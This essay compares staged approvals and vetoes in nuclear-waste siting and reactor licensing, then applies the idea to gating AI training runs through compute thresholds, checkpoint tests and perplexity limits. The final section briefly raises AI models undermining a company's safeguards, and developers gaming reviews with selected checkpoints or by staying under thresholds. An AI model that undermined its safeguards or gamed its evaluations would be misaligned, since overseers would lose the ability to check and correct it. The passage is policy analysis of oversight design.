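President Trump signed the Senate's permitting bill on 3 December 2026, and its limits on revoking or reopening permits may make some late vetoes harder. The law firm Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* says the limits cover permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026, with exceptions such as a change in the law or the need to prevent urgent harm. If courts apply the limits to section 404(c), EPA could rarely repeat what it did at Spruce. That might encourage EPA to object earlier, when it knows less about the project. CBS News' *Trump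 signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats criticised the restriction on revoking permits granted under earlier presidents.

### Finland asks the municipality first

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years. Several countries plan to bury it in a repository, a network of tunnels deep in the rock. A repository benefits the whole country, but the people of one district have to live above it.

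In 1983, Finland's government set a timetable for finding a site. The nuclear companies first examined the whole country and then studied a few sites in detail. A 1987 law required the chosen municipality's consent before the government could make a "decision in principle", a declaration that a nuclear facility is in the overall interest of society. The municipality does not have to explain a refusal.

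In 1999 Posiva, the company the nuclear utilities had set up to dispose of their spent fuel, proposed Olkiluoto as the site, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The local council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. The government issued its decision in principle that December, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. After that, Eurajoki could still comment on the project but could no longer stop it.

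Excavation began in 2004, partly to study the rock at full depth, and the government granted a construction licence in 2015. Posiva applied for an operating licence in December 2021. The ministry wanted the nuclear regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The regulator published a favourable opinion on 4 August 2026. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

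eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that the government granted the licence, the first of its kind in the world, on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began. Posiva still cannot bury any fuel until it completes its tests and the regulator inspects the facility. The operating licence came almost 27 years after Eurajoki consented, so early agreement did not lead to a quick opening. But the safety review caused the long final delay, not a renewed fight over the site.

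### Sweden's late vote

In Sweden the power to refuse comes much later. Protesters had disrupted test drilling in the 1980s, so in 1992 SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, invited municipalities to volunteer for preliminary studies. Voters rejected further work in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997. Neither vote was a formal veto, but SKB left both places before anyone had spent much money there.

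Throughout this period, Swedish law required the industry to submit its research programme for review every three years. The regulator asked universities, municipalities and environmental groups for comments, and the government could then set conditions for the next round of research. These reviews let critics raise problems, and gave SKB time to respond, years before it applied for a permit.

SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, in 2009 and applied for permission in March 2011. In January 2018 the radiation safety regulator recommended approval, while the environmental court advised against it unless SKB could provide better evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB supplied more evidence in 2019, and Östhammar's council voted 38 to 11 in favour in October 2020. The government approved the repository in January 2022, almost 11 years after the application,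 and the court issued an environmental permit in October 2024. Construction began in January 2025.

Östhammar could legally have refused the repository in 2020, after decades of research and nearly a decade of formal review. The government could have overridden a refusal if the repository was of the greatest national importance and no better site was available. Östhammar did not refuse, so it is unknown how the public would have reacted to an override.

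### Yucca Mountain and the power to do nothing

In 1982 Congress told the US Department of Energy to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The state had little political influence at the time, and many Nevadans felt Congress had picked it for that reason.

President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, formally objected in April, and by July both houses of Congress had voted to override him. The state lost its legal veto but continued to oppose the site. It filed lawsuits and refused water rights, and in 2007 one of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader.

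The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in 2008. Under President Obama it tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress provided no more money for licensing after 2011. In 2013 an appeals court ordered the nuclear regulator to continue with its remaining funds. The regulator's staff completed their safety report in early 2015 and found that the proposal met most of the requirements, but they did not recommend authorising construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. Congress then declined several requests to fund the remaining work. The government, which had promised to start collecting fuel in 1998, has paid the utilities more than ten billion dollars in damages.

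Congress was able to stop the Yucca Mountain repository without finding it unsafe. Nobody had to publish reasons that a court could examine, and nobody had made a formal objection that the developer could meet by redesigning the repository. A formal refusal would at least have allowed the government to start looking for another site.

How much power officials gain by doing nothing depends on whether the law lets a project proceed without their decision. A first drug trial can start if the FDA has not objected within 30 days, but the Yucca Mountain project stops if Congress doesn't fund it. The 2026 permitting law moves some American decisions closer to the drug trial rule. As Hunton explains, a state that fails to decide within the review period, generally one year, loses its right to refuse a water quality certificate. Developers can also go to court when agencies miss certain deadlines.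 These rules prevent an office from blocking a project by not responding, but an overworked office may let a bad project through by accident.

### Is an early veto better than a late one?

Supporters of consent-based siting argue that communities able to refuse a project early are more likely to accept it, and that their agreement will last. In 2012 a US government commission, set up after the retreat from Yucca Mountain, recommended this approach and pointed to Finland and Sweden as successes.

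| | Finland | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search begins | 1983 | 1992, with volunteers | 1982 |
| Formal local or state decision | Consent in 2000 | Consent in 2020 | Objection in 2002, overridden |
| Years from search to that decision | 17 | 28 | 20 |
| Outcome | Operating licence in 2026 | Under construction since 2025 | No licensing funds since 2011 |

The comparison supports the claim about lasting approval better than the claim about speed. Approvals in Finland and Sweden survived changes of government, while the American approval lasted less than a decade. But Finland took 43 years to get from the start of its search to an operating licence. Sweden's formal veto came even later in the process than Nevada's, so timing cannot explain why its project survived. A more likely explanation is that people in Storuman and Malå could make SKB leave, so the company ended up in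 communities that were willing to have it.

In that case, an early veto works mainly by sorting willing communities from unwilling ones, and it may not persuade anybody. It also costs the developer less than a late one. A developer refused after a preliminary study can go elsewhere, while one refused after 20 years of drilling may have no other site. The Two Forks refusal was late and expensive. At Pebble, EPA made its proposal early but later withdrew it, which left the developer without a lasting answer.

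Early vetoes can also prevent approval altogether. In January 2013 Cumbria, a county in north-west England, voted to leave the British search for a repository, although two of its district councils wanted to continue. Britain had to start the search again. Both levels of local government had to agree, so each had a veto, which makes false rejections more likely, as with the invented dams. An early veto is not always necessary, however. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for military nuclear waste in New Mexico, opened in 1999 although the state had no absolute veto. The plant did have strong support in the nearby town of Carlsbad.

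Geology may explain part of the difference between Finland, Sweden and the United States. The two Nordic repositories are in old, hard bedrock and use almost the same design, with copper canisters surrounded by clay. Yucca Mountain is made of volcanic rock, and critics disputed how quickly water would move through it. But the American regulator's staff did not reject the site on geological grounds, and the money ran out before a licensing board could hear Nevada's objections.

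Trust and familiarity are at least as plausible explanations. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, which employed many residents and paid local taxes. Nevada had no commercial reactors, but the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there for decades. Money also mattered. Posiva helped Eurajoki pay for a new home for the elderly. In Sweden the industry promised the two finalist municipalities up to two billion kronor for local development, and gave three-quarters to the one it did not choose. This split made both municipalities less likely to support the project only for the money, and the loser less likely to feel cheated.

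Three national programmes are too few to separate these explanations. If each programme had an even chance of lasting regardless of its rules on consent, there would still be a one in eight chance that the two with local consent would survive and the one without it would fail. The Finnish and Swedish cases are also not fully independent, because the companies shared a design and years of research.

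### Consent before the evidence is in

A community that decides early also decides with less information. In 2007, seven years after Eurajoki consented, researchers in Stockholm published results suggesting that copper could corrode in water without oxygen. Other scientists disputed this, and both regulators eventually accepted the copper canisters. Östhammar's councillors had not yet voted when the results came out, so they could follow the dispute before deciding.

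*One Step at a Time*, a 2003 report by a committee of the US National Academies, proposed "adaptive staging" to deal with such late discoveries. The developer plans each stage partly to learn something, then reconsiders the route and can continue, change the design, pause or go back a step. The report contrasts this with ordinary, or "linear", staging, where the route is fixed and the main question at each milestone is whether the developer is ready to continue.

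Besides the gates, this requires the developer to keep updating and publishing its safety case, record why it made each decision, and listen to outsiders before it makes the next one. The developer must also be able to reverse its decisions in practice. For a repository, that means canisters that workers can retrieve, somewhere safe to put them and enough money to do the work. The committee suggested beginning with a pilot stage, in which the operator would bury a small amount of waste and monitor it before expanding. An ordinary repository licence, by contrast, could allow the operator to bury all the waste on schedule, with no practical way to retrieve it.

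Reversibility has drawbacks. Spare storage costs money, and tunnels that stay open for monitoring may be less secure than sealed ones. If every decision can be reopened, a town that agreed to one repository may end up with a different one. The committee had no completed spent-fuel repository on which to test its advice.

Finland's licence has some of these features. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must submit a new safety assessment and update its long-term safety case within ten years. The facility will handle at most 60 canisters a year, so no more than 600 of about 3,300 will be underground by then. If the assessment reveals a serious flaw, Posiva can still change its plans for the remaining fuel, but it would have to dig up the buried canisters to change how that fuel is stored.

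## Redesign during review in nuclear power

A company building a reactor has less freedom than Posiva to change its design partway through. Once the concrete has set, moving a pipe by a metre can mean drilling through a thick wall, recalculating the loads on it and paying other crews to wait. American utilities nevertheless redesigned their reactors throughout construction in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes because a regulator required it and sometimes because their own drawings were incomplete.

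### Permission to build an unfinished design

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of American reactors in 1975, it inherited a two-step licensing system. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and, when the plant was nearly finished, an operating licence to run it. Opponents could challenge the plant at both steps, as Lochbaum (2014) explains in *Nuclear Licensing*.

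The construction permit required only a preliminary design. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal to rewrite many of the agency's rules, explains how this came about. In the 1960s, regulators gave "provisional" permits to companies that had not yet supplied all the technical information. Regulators almost never replaced these with final permits, so in 1970 they dropped the word "provisional" and kept the same test. A company could therefore spend years building a plant without knowing whether the regulator would accept the finished plant.

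Starting construction early let engineers improve the design during the years of building, but it also meant that reviewers saw the full design only after crews had built much of it. Utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation, and drawings often reached the site shortly before the crews needed them. Regulators were also still learning. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while checking for air leaks with a candle, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once. The NRC later required companies to separate or shield the cables of backup systems. In half-built plants, companies had to pull out cables and reroute them to make a change that would have been easy on a drawing.

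### Shoreham's last gate

In the mid-1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company planned to build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, for less than $100 million. It then increased the reactor's size by about half, and received a construction permit in 1973. The plant was essentially complete by the mid-1980s and ultimately cost more than $5 billion. Changing safety rules were partly responsible, but the builders caused many of the problems themselves. The crankshaft of a backup diesel generator broke during tests in 1983. New York's utility regulator later blamed the company's mismanagement for more than $1 billion of the cost.

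After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began requiring an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham is, decided that no plan could safely evacuate the narrow island, and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The NRC allowed tests at Shoreham at up to 5 percent of full power in 1985, and in 1987 it changed its rules so it could judge a plan written by the company alone.

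In February 1989 the company agreed to give up the plant in a settlement with the state. The NRC granted a full-power licence two months later, but Shoreham never ran commercially. The state took it over for one dollar and dismantled it, which cost more because the low-power tests had made parts of the reactor radioactive. Long Island's electricity customers went on paying for the plant.

The last gate came after the company had spent almost all the money, yet the county's main objection, which was about evacuation, concerned the shape of Long Island, already known in 1965. A gate that settled the evacuation question before construction would have cost very little, whichever way the decision went. Some questions, such as whether the diesel generators work, can only be answered at the end, but the two-step system also left questions that could have been settled early open until the plant was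 finished.

### The changes after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building, the thick steel and concrete structure around the reactor, kept most of the radioactive material inside.

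The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and in 1980 it published a long list of required changes. Companies had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open, vents to release gas trapped at the top of the reactor's cooling system, and better displays of the core's condition. They also had to redesign confusing control rooms, train operators on more kinds of accident and keep an engineer with safety training on every shift.

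Some of these changes were cheap and addressed exactly what had gone wrong, but others required far more work, especially at plants under construction. The NRC also wanted more documentation of how crews placed concrete and tested steel, and had begun stationing its own inspectors at construction sites.

### What redesign added to the cost

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest on loans. According to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, they found that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke calls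 new safety requirements for half-built plants the best-documented reason for the rise in American costs.

The accident probably does not explain the whole difference. Costs were already rising quickly before 1979, and slow projects were more likely to be under construction when the accident happened. If companies start equal numbers of five-year and ten-year projects at a steady rate, two-thirds of the plants under construction on any given date will be ten-year projects. The plants under construction at the time of the accident would therefore look worse than the average plant even if the NRC had changed nothing.

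Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight cost leaves out interest and accused Lovering and her colleagues of choosing data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures. Interest matters a good deal when judging delay. At 7 percent, a plant with an overnight cost of 5 billion dollars, spent evenly, costs about 6 billion if it takes five years to build and just over 7 billion if it takes ten. Overnight cost is still useful for comparing construction in countries with different interest rates, but it understates what a long review or a slow builder costs the utility's customers.

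Lovering and her colleagues found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in some. This suggests that safe reactors do not have to become more expensive over time. But Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea, where construction has been relatively fast.

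Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the increase in American plant costs. Across 107 plants, the average cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not prevent this, and for three of the four most common reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

One study divided the cost of a plant with one common design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase. The reactor design stayed the same in the comparison, so the increase came mainly from the work around the reactor. A government cost database listed a growing number of safety rules, the companies' reactions to them, late drawings, repeated rework and low morale as causes.

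To measure the share due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a more detailed model of the plant's containment building. They calculated how much several factors contributed to the increase in its cost, including wages, the thickness of the steel and how much concrete a worker could place in an hour. They then used patents, technical papers and evidence from construction sites to attribute these changes to broader causes. Inspections and other safety-related interruptions accounted for about 30 percent of the increase between 1976 and 2017. Other losses of productivity on site accounted for about 40 percent, and research and development, mainly new designs, for the remaining 30 percent.

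The 30 percent figure covers only the rise in the cost of the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The figure may understate the effect of regulation on that building, because Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed some of the slowdown from stricter quality standards to research and development. They did the same with a new steel shell five times as thick as the old one, although engineers had changed the design partly so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help.

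But regulation cannot explain all of the wasted time. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of unproductive time. A company with such shortages would have had trouble building a reactor even under the rules of 1965.

### How much safer reactors became

The benefit is harder to measure than the cost because serious accidents are rare. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island core melted, and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. This apparent improvement could be due to chance, because even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have fallen within the first 500 of those 4,500 years about one time in nine.

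Engineers therefore also estimate the risk with models that combine the chances of equipment failures and operator errors. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor overheats badly enough to damage its fuel. In 1990 the NRC published estimates for five plants, ranging from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 3,000 per year, not counting earthquakes and fires. The highest estimate was for Zion, near Chicago, where the loss of one cooling system could make pump seals leak. The owner's changes to procedures and equipment cut the estimate to roughly a fifth of its original value.

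The Zion result is good evidence that a specific redesign can greatly reduce a plant's estimated risk at a modest cost. It does not show how much all the changes made after Three Mile Island improved the safety of American reactors. Methods for estimating risk also improved over time, so part of any apparent fall in risk may come from changes in the models.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a package of changes cuts a reactor's risk of core damage from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. If an accident would cost 10 billion dollars, the package saves 4 million dollars a year on average, or 160 million over 40 years. If an accident would cost 100 billion, the package saves 1.6 billion over the same period. In either case, the package would not be worthwhile if it added 2 billion dollars to the cost of a plant, though a valve indicator included in it might save far more than it cost. Officials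 therefore need to judge the changes one by one to keep the useful ones.

### A test for each new requirement

The NRC's backfit rule limits when the agency can require changes, called backfits, to a plant it has already licensed or a design it has approved. Under the version adopted in the 1980s, the agency must generally show that a change would substantially increase safety and that this gain justifies the cost. It does not have to weigh the cost of changes that plants need to comply with existing rules or to protect the public adequately.

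Both parts of the rule applied after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to be able to keep their fuel cool during a long loss of power, for example with portable pumps and generators. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefit exceeded the cost. Its staff also proposed filters for the emergency vents of 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The staff admitted that the benefits they could quantify did not exceed the cost, but argued that other considerations justified the filters. In 2013 the commissioners declined to require them.

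Whether that was a mistake depends on how much weight to give rare disasters and harms that are hard to put a dollar value on, such as the loss of a town. The rule at least made the disagreement explicit. But it would have been little help to a company building a plant from a preliminary design in the 1970s, because it limits the reopening of settled questions, and the NRC had not yet settled the final design. The rule also has no effect on redesign caused by the builder's own mistakes.

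### Settling the design before construction

In 1989 the NRC added a new licensing system, Part 52 of its regulations, alongside the old one. Federal Register (2007) describes it as a reform for future plants. A reactor company can have a standard design certified through a public rulemaking, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant that uses it. At the hearing on that licence, opponents can challenge the utility's departures from the certified design but not the design itself.

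The combined licence also sets the acceptance tests, so the company and the NRC agree in advance on what counts as success, as in a drug trial. For each important system, the licence states what the company must inspect, test or analyse and what result it must get. For example, a pump might have to deliver a certain flow. The NRC must find that the plant has met all the criteria before the company can load fuel.

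Part 52 sorts the information in a certified design into tiers, some harder to change than others. A company that wants to depart from the top tier needs an exemption from the NRC, even when the change has little to do with safety. In the lowest tier, the company can decide whether a change is small enough to make without approval.

Britain's Generic Design Assessment settles some design questions early by letting a reactor company submit a design to ONR and the environmental regulators before anyone has chosen a site or ordered a plant. If the regulators are satisfied, they accept the design but list questions for the operator to resolve later. ONR can still review the detailed design during construction and use hold points, as it has at Hinkley Point C. The process is voluntary, and the result is less final than an American certification.

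### Why Vogtle and Hinkley Point C ran late

Two large projects have now tested these systems. Vogtle, in Georgia, added two reactors to an existing plant under the NRC's first combined licence. Hinkley Point C uses the EPR, a French-German design that went through Britain's assessment.

| | Vogtle units 3 and 4 | Hinkley Point C |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator accepted the design | 2006, and an amended version in 2011 | 2012 |
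| Project received its licence | February 2012 | November 2012 |
| Early cost estimate | 14 billion dollars | 18 billion pounds in 2015 prices |
| Later cost | More than 35 billion dollars | 31 to 35 billion pounds in 2015 prices, as estimated in January 2024 |
| First unit planned | 2016 | 2025 |
| First unit in operation | July 2023 | 2029 to 2031, as estimated in January 2024 |

Review slowed construction at Vogtle. In 2012 the steel reinforcement in the foundation of the first new reactor did not match the certified design, and the company had to get a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete in March 2013. It needed many more amendments later. *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52*, a paper by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main American lobby group, argues that waiting for approval forced companies to reorder work and move crews.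 It proposes that in urgent cases companies should be able to keep building and complete the paperwork afterwards. The NRC now accepts that some of the changes that needed approval at Vogtle may not have been important to safety.

But most of Vogtle's delay came from the builders. The design was not complete enough for construction, and a factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactor and was in charge of construction, went bankrupt in March 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in the industry's cost guidelines. The South Carolina project had the same type of licence, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about 9 billion dollars.

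The last gate worked much better at Vogtle than at Shoreham. The NRC found in August 2022 that the first unit had met almost 400 acceptance criteria, and the company loaded fuel two months later. Evidence from the Fukushima accident had earlier tested the finality of the system's approvals. The NRC issued Vogtle's licence less than a year after the accident. Its chairman voted against the licence because it did not require the company to complete the resulting safety changes before operation. The other four commissioners thought the agency could impose those changes separately, and it soon did.

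The French company EDF says it made 7,000 design changes to Hinkley Point C to satisfy British rules, and that the plant needed 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete as a result. During the design assessment, for example, British regulators wanted a backup safety system that did not depend on computers. EDF's totals do not show how many changes the regulators insisted on, how many came from EDF's own reading of the rules, or what each one did for safety, so we can't tell whether the extra steel and concrete were a sensible precaution or a waste.

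The assessment, which ran from 2007 to 2012, did not delay construction. EDF and the British government did not sign the final contracts until September 2016, mainly because of negotiations over subsidies and financing. When EDF raised its cost estimate in January 2024, it blamed the cost of civil construction and the extra time needed to install equipment and cables, and also cited inflation, labour shortages and the pandemic. Some of the extra construction work resulted from the design changes, so the regulators probably caused more delay than the time they spent reviewing, but less than EDF's figure of 7,000 changes would imply.

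### American deadlines from 2025

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires a complete revision of the NRC's regulations. The NRC must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The deadlines pause only if the applicant fails to do its part, and caps on the NRC's fees enforce them. The order also requires the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for when it can demand design changes after construction has begun.

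The July 2026 proposal would carry out that instruction by no longer letting the NRC change a certified design in order to make plants more alike. It would also let companies make certain changes to top-tier information without an exemption. The second measure may matter more, because the Vogtle project lost time over changes that its builders wanted. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to consider the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That would be after the order's deadline of November 2026.

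Another part of the proposal would let companies begin some construction as soon as the NRC has accepted an application for review, subject to conditions on safety, security and the environment. This could save a lot of time on a sound project, but it has the same drawback as letting a pipeline company keep building during a supplementary review.

The agency has finished some of the other new rules. It adopted Part 53, a voluntary licensing route open to many kinds of reactor, in March 2026, about 21 months before the deadline set by Congress (Power Magazine, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that under Part 53 the applicant proposes its own measures of risk and uses a detailed model of possible accidents to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment. This should reduce exemptions for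 reactors not cooled by water. It also makes approval depend more on the quality of the models, and a new type of reactor has little operating experience to check them against.

A rule published on 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for finishing contested hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a proposal to make opponents argue the merits of their objections before it decided whether to hear them. In October the agency made it easier for companies to reuse test data from the Energy and Defense departments. Opponents of the change, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it would weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate each commercial project itself.

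It will have to do so with fewer experienced people. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop. As with drug reviews, a deadline is less likely to weaken scrutiny if the regulator has enough skilled staff to meet it.

The most prominent recent permit was issued under the old two-step system. On 4 March 2026 the NRC authorised TerraPower, a company developing a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, to build its first plant at Kemmerer in Wyoming. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than the agency had expected. The permit came two years after the application. The NRC stressed that the permit did not approve the design. TerraPower expects to finish construction in early 2031 and will then need an operating licence.

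The two-step route makes sense for a new kind of reactor, since the company will probably learn things during construction and should be free to act on them. But TerraPower takes on some of the risk that ruined Shoreham's owners. It can reduce that risk by settling, as early as possible, questions that do not depend on the finished plant, such as evacuation.

### Britain's taskforce

In November 2025, a British government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former competition regulator, published its final report. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argued that regulation was an important cause of high costs. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that the taskforce called for a "radical reset" and made 47 recommendations. One was that a single commission should make the final decision when several regulators have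 a say in a project. Such a commission could settle conflicting demands for redesign, which otherwise fall on the developer, and would reduce the number of bodies with a veto.

The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents the companies that would benefit, welcomed the report and said costly and bureaucratic processes had too often hindered new plants. Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), from a centre-right think tank, also supported it and highlighted its criticism of "gold-plating", meaning requirements that go beyond what safety justifies. Conservation groups, including the Wildlife Trusts, opposed the recommendations that would loosen protection for habitats. The UK government accepted the recommendations and plans to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

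The simplest way to avoid redesign is to build the same plant again, and Britain is already trying this. Sizewell C copies Hinkley Point C as closely as its site allows, and EDF estimates that this will cut costs by 20 percent, according to the law firm Linklaters, which worked on the project. EDF may not achieve this saving, since repeating a reactor design did not make American plants cheaper. Those plants shared a reactor but often differed in the buildings, pipes and cables around it. Sizewell C will get the full benefit only if EDF copies those too and turns down some improvements its engineers would like to make.

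## What a stage could be in an AI training run

A reactor company can settle most of a plant's design before construction starts. An AI company can plan the data, software and chips for a training run in advance, but the model's abilities emerge only during training. A government that wanted to approve a run in stages would therefore have to choose stopping points in a fairly continuous process. AI companies already use some stopping points of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that company policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after release, and set conditions for halting development.

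### The plan before pretraining

Before pretraining, a reviewer can examine how much computing power the developer will use, how it will protect the weights from theft and who will have the authority to stop the run. But nobody can reliably list the abilities the finished model will have. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not at all clear in advance when the company's models would become highly capable in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics.

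The company loses little if it is refused approval at this point, because it can use the chips it has bought or rented for other work. There is also no new model yet that could do harm. But the reviewer has little evidence to justify a refusal. A review at this stage suits questions that don't depend on the model's abilities, just as officials could have settled whether Long Island could be evacuated before anyone built the Shoreham nuclear plant.

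If only "new" models needed approval, a developer could avoid it by continuing to train an existing model or by calling a large run an experiment. The rule would not cover a good deal of frontier training.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold places a gate or a legal duty at a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), and a 2025 California law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer that passes either threshold takes on legal duties but doesn't have to stop and wait for permission. The run described earlier, on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one on its 29th.

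Compute is easy to measure because it depends only on the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Electricity use and a cloud provider's records provide a rough check. The company also knows the total in advance, so it can plan for a stop.

Compute is a poor guide to capability, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, too little to trigger a gate at 10²⁶. If the government lowered the threshold to keep up, the gate would also cover many harmless models. A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by giving a finished model more compute while it works on each question.

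OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, used "effective" compute, a measure meant to account for improvements in training methods. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post from the time, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute tracks capability better than raw compute does, but someone has to estimate how much the methods have improved, and the company is best placed to do that.

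Doublings are also unevenly spaced in time. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the last doubling takes the final 50 days, which could pass without a test. Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, supported testing at close intervals. It cited research in which models acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, over a fivefold increase in compute. If a company tested only at every fivefold increase, the final gap between tests would run from day 20 to day 100.

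### Testing a checkpoint

A checkpoint lets reviewers test the model itself. While the model only predicts text in an isolated cluster, the company's main risks are losing the money already spent on the run and having the weights stolen. But a partly trained model can look weaker than it is because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. To account for this, OpenAI's 2023 framework called for training a copy further on dangerous tasks before testing it. Even a good test covers only that checkpoint, and the model may gain new abilities a week later.

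A developer could submit a checkpoint chosen to look good, test it half-heartedly, or train several versions and show the reviewer only one. Random inspections and a complete log of saved checkpoints would make this harder.

OpenAI has begun to let some outsiders see checkpoints. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to undermine the company's safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material from its reports, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

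### Perplexity as a threshold

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, made the proposal more general. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, defined partly by perplexity and other tests. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

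A language model predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next in a passage. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this cube root, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

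Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead. With natural logarithms, the two models score 1.39 and 0.69. Pachocki published these figures for OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
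| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI reported all of these figures from its own measurements on internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

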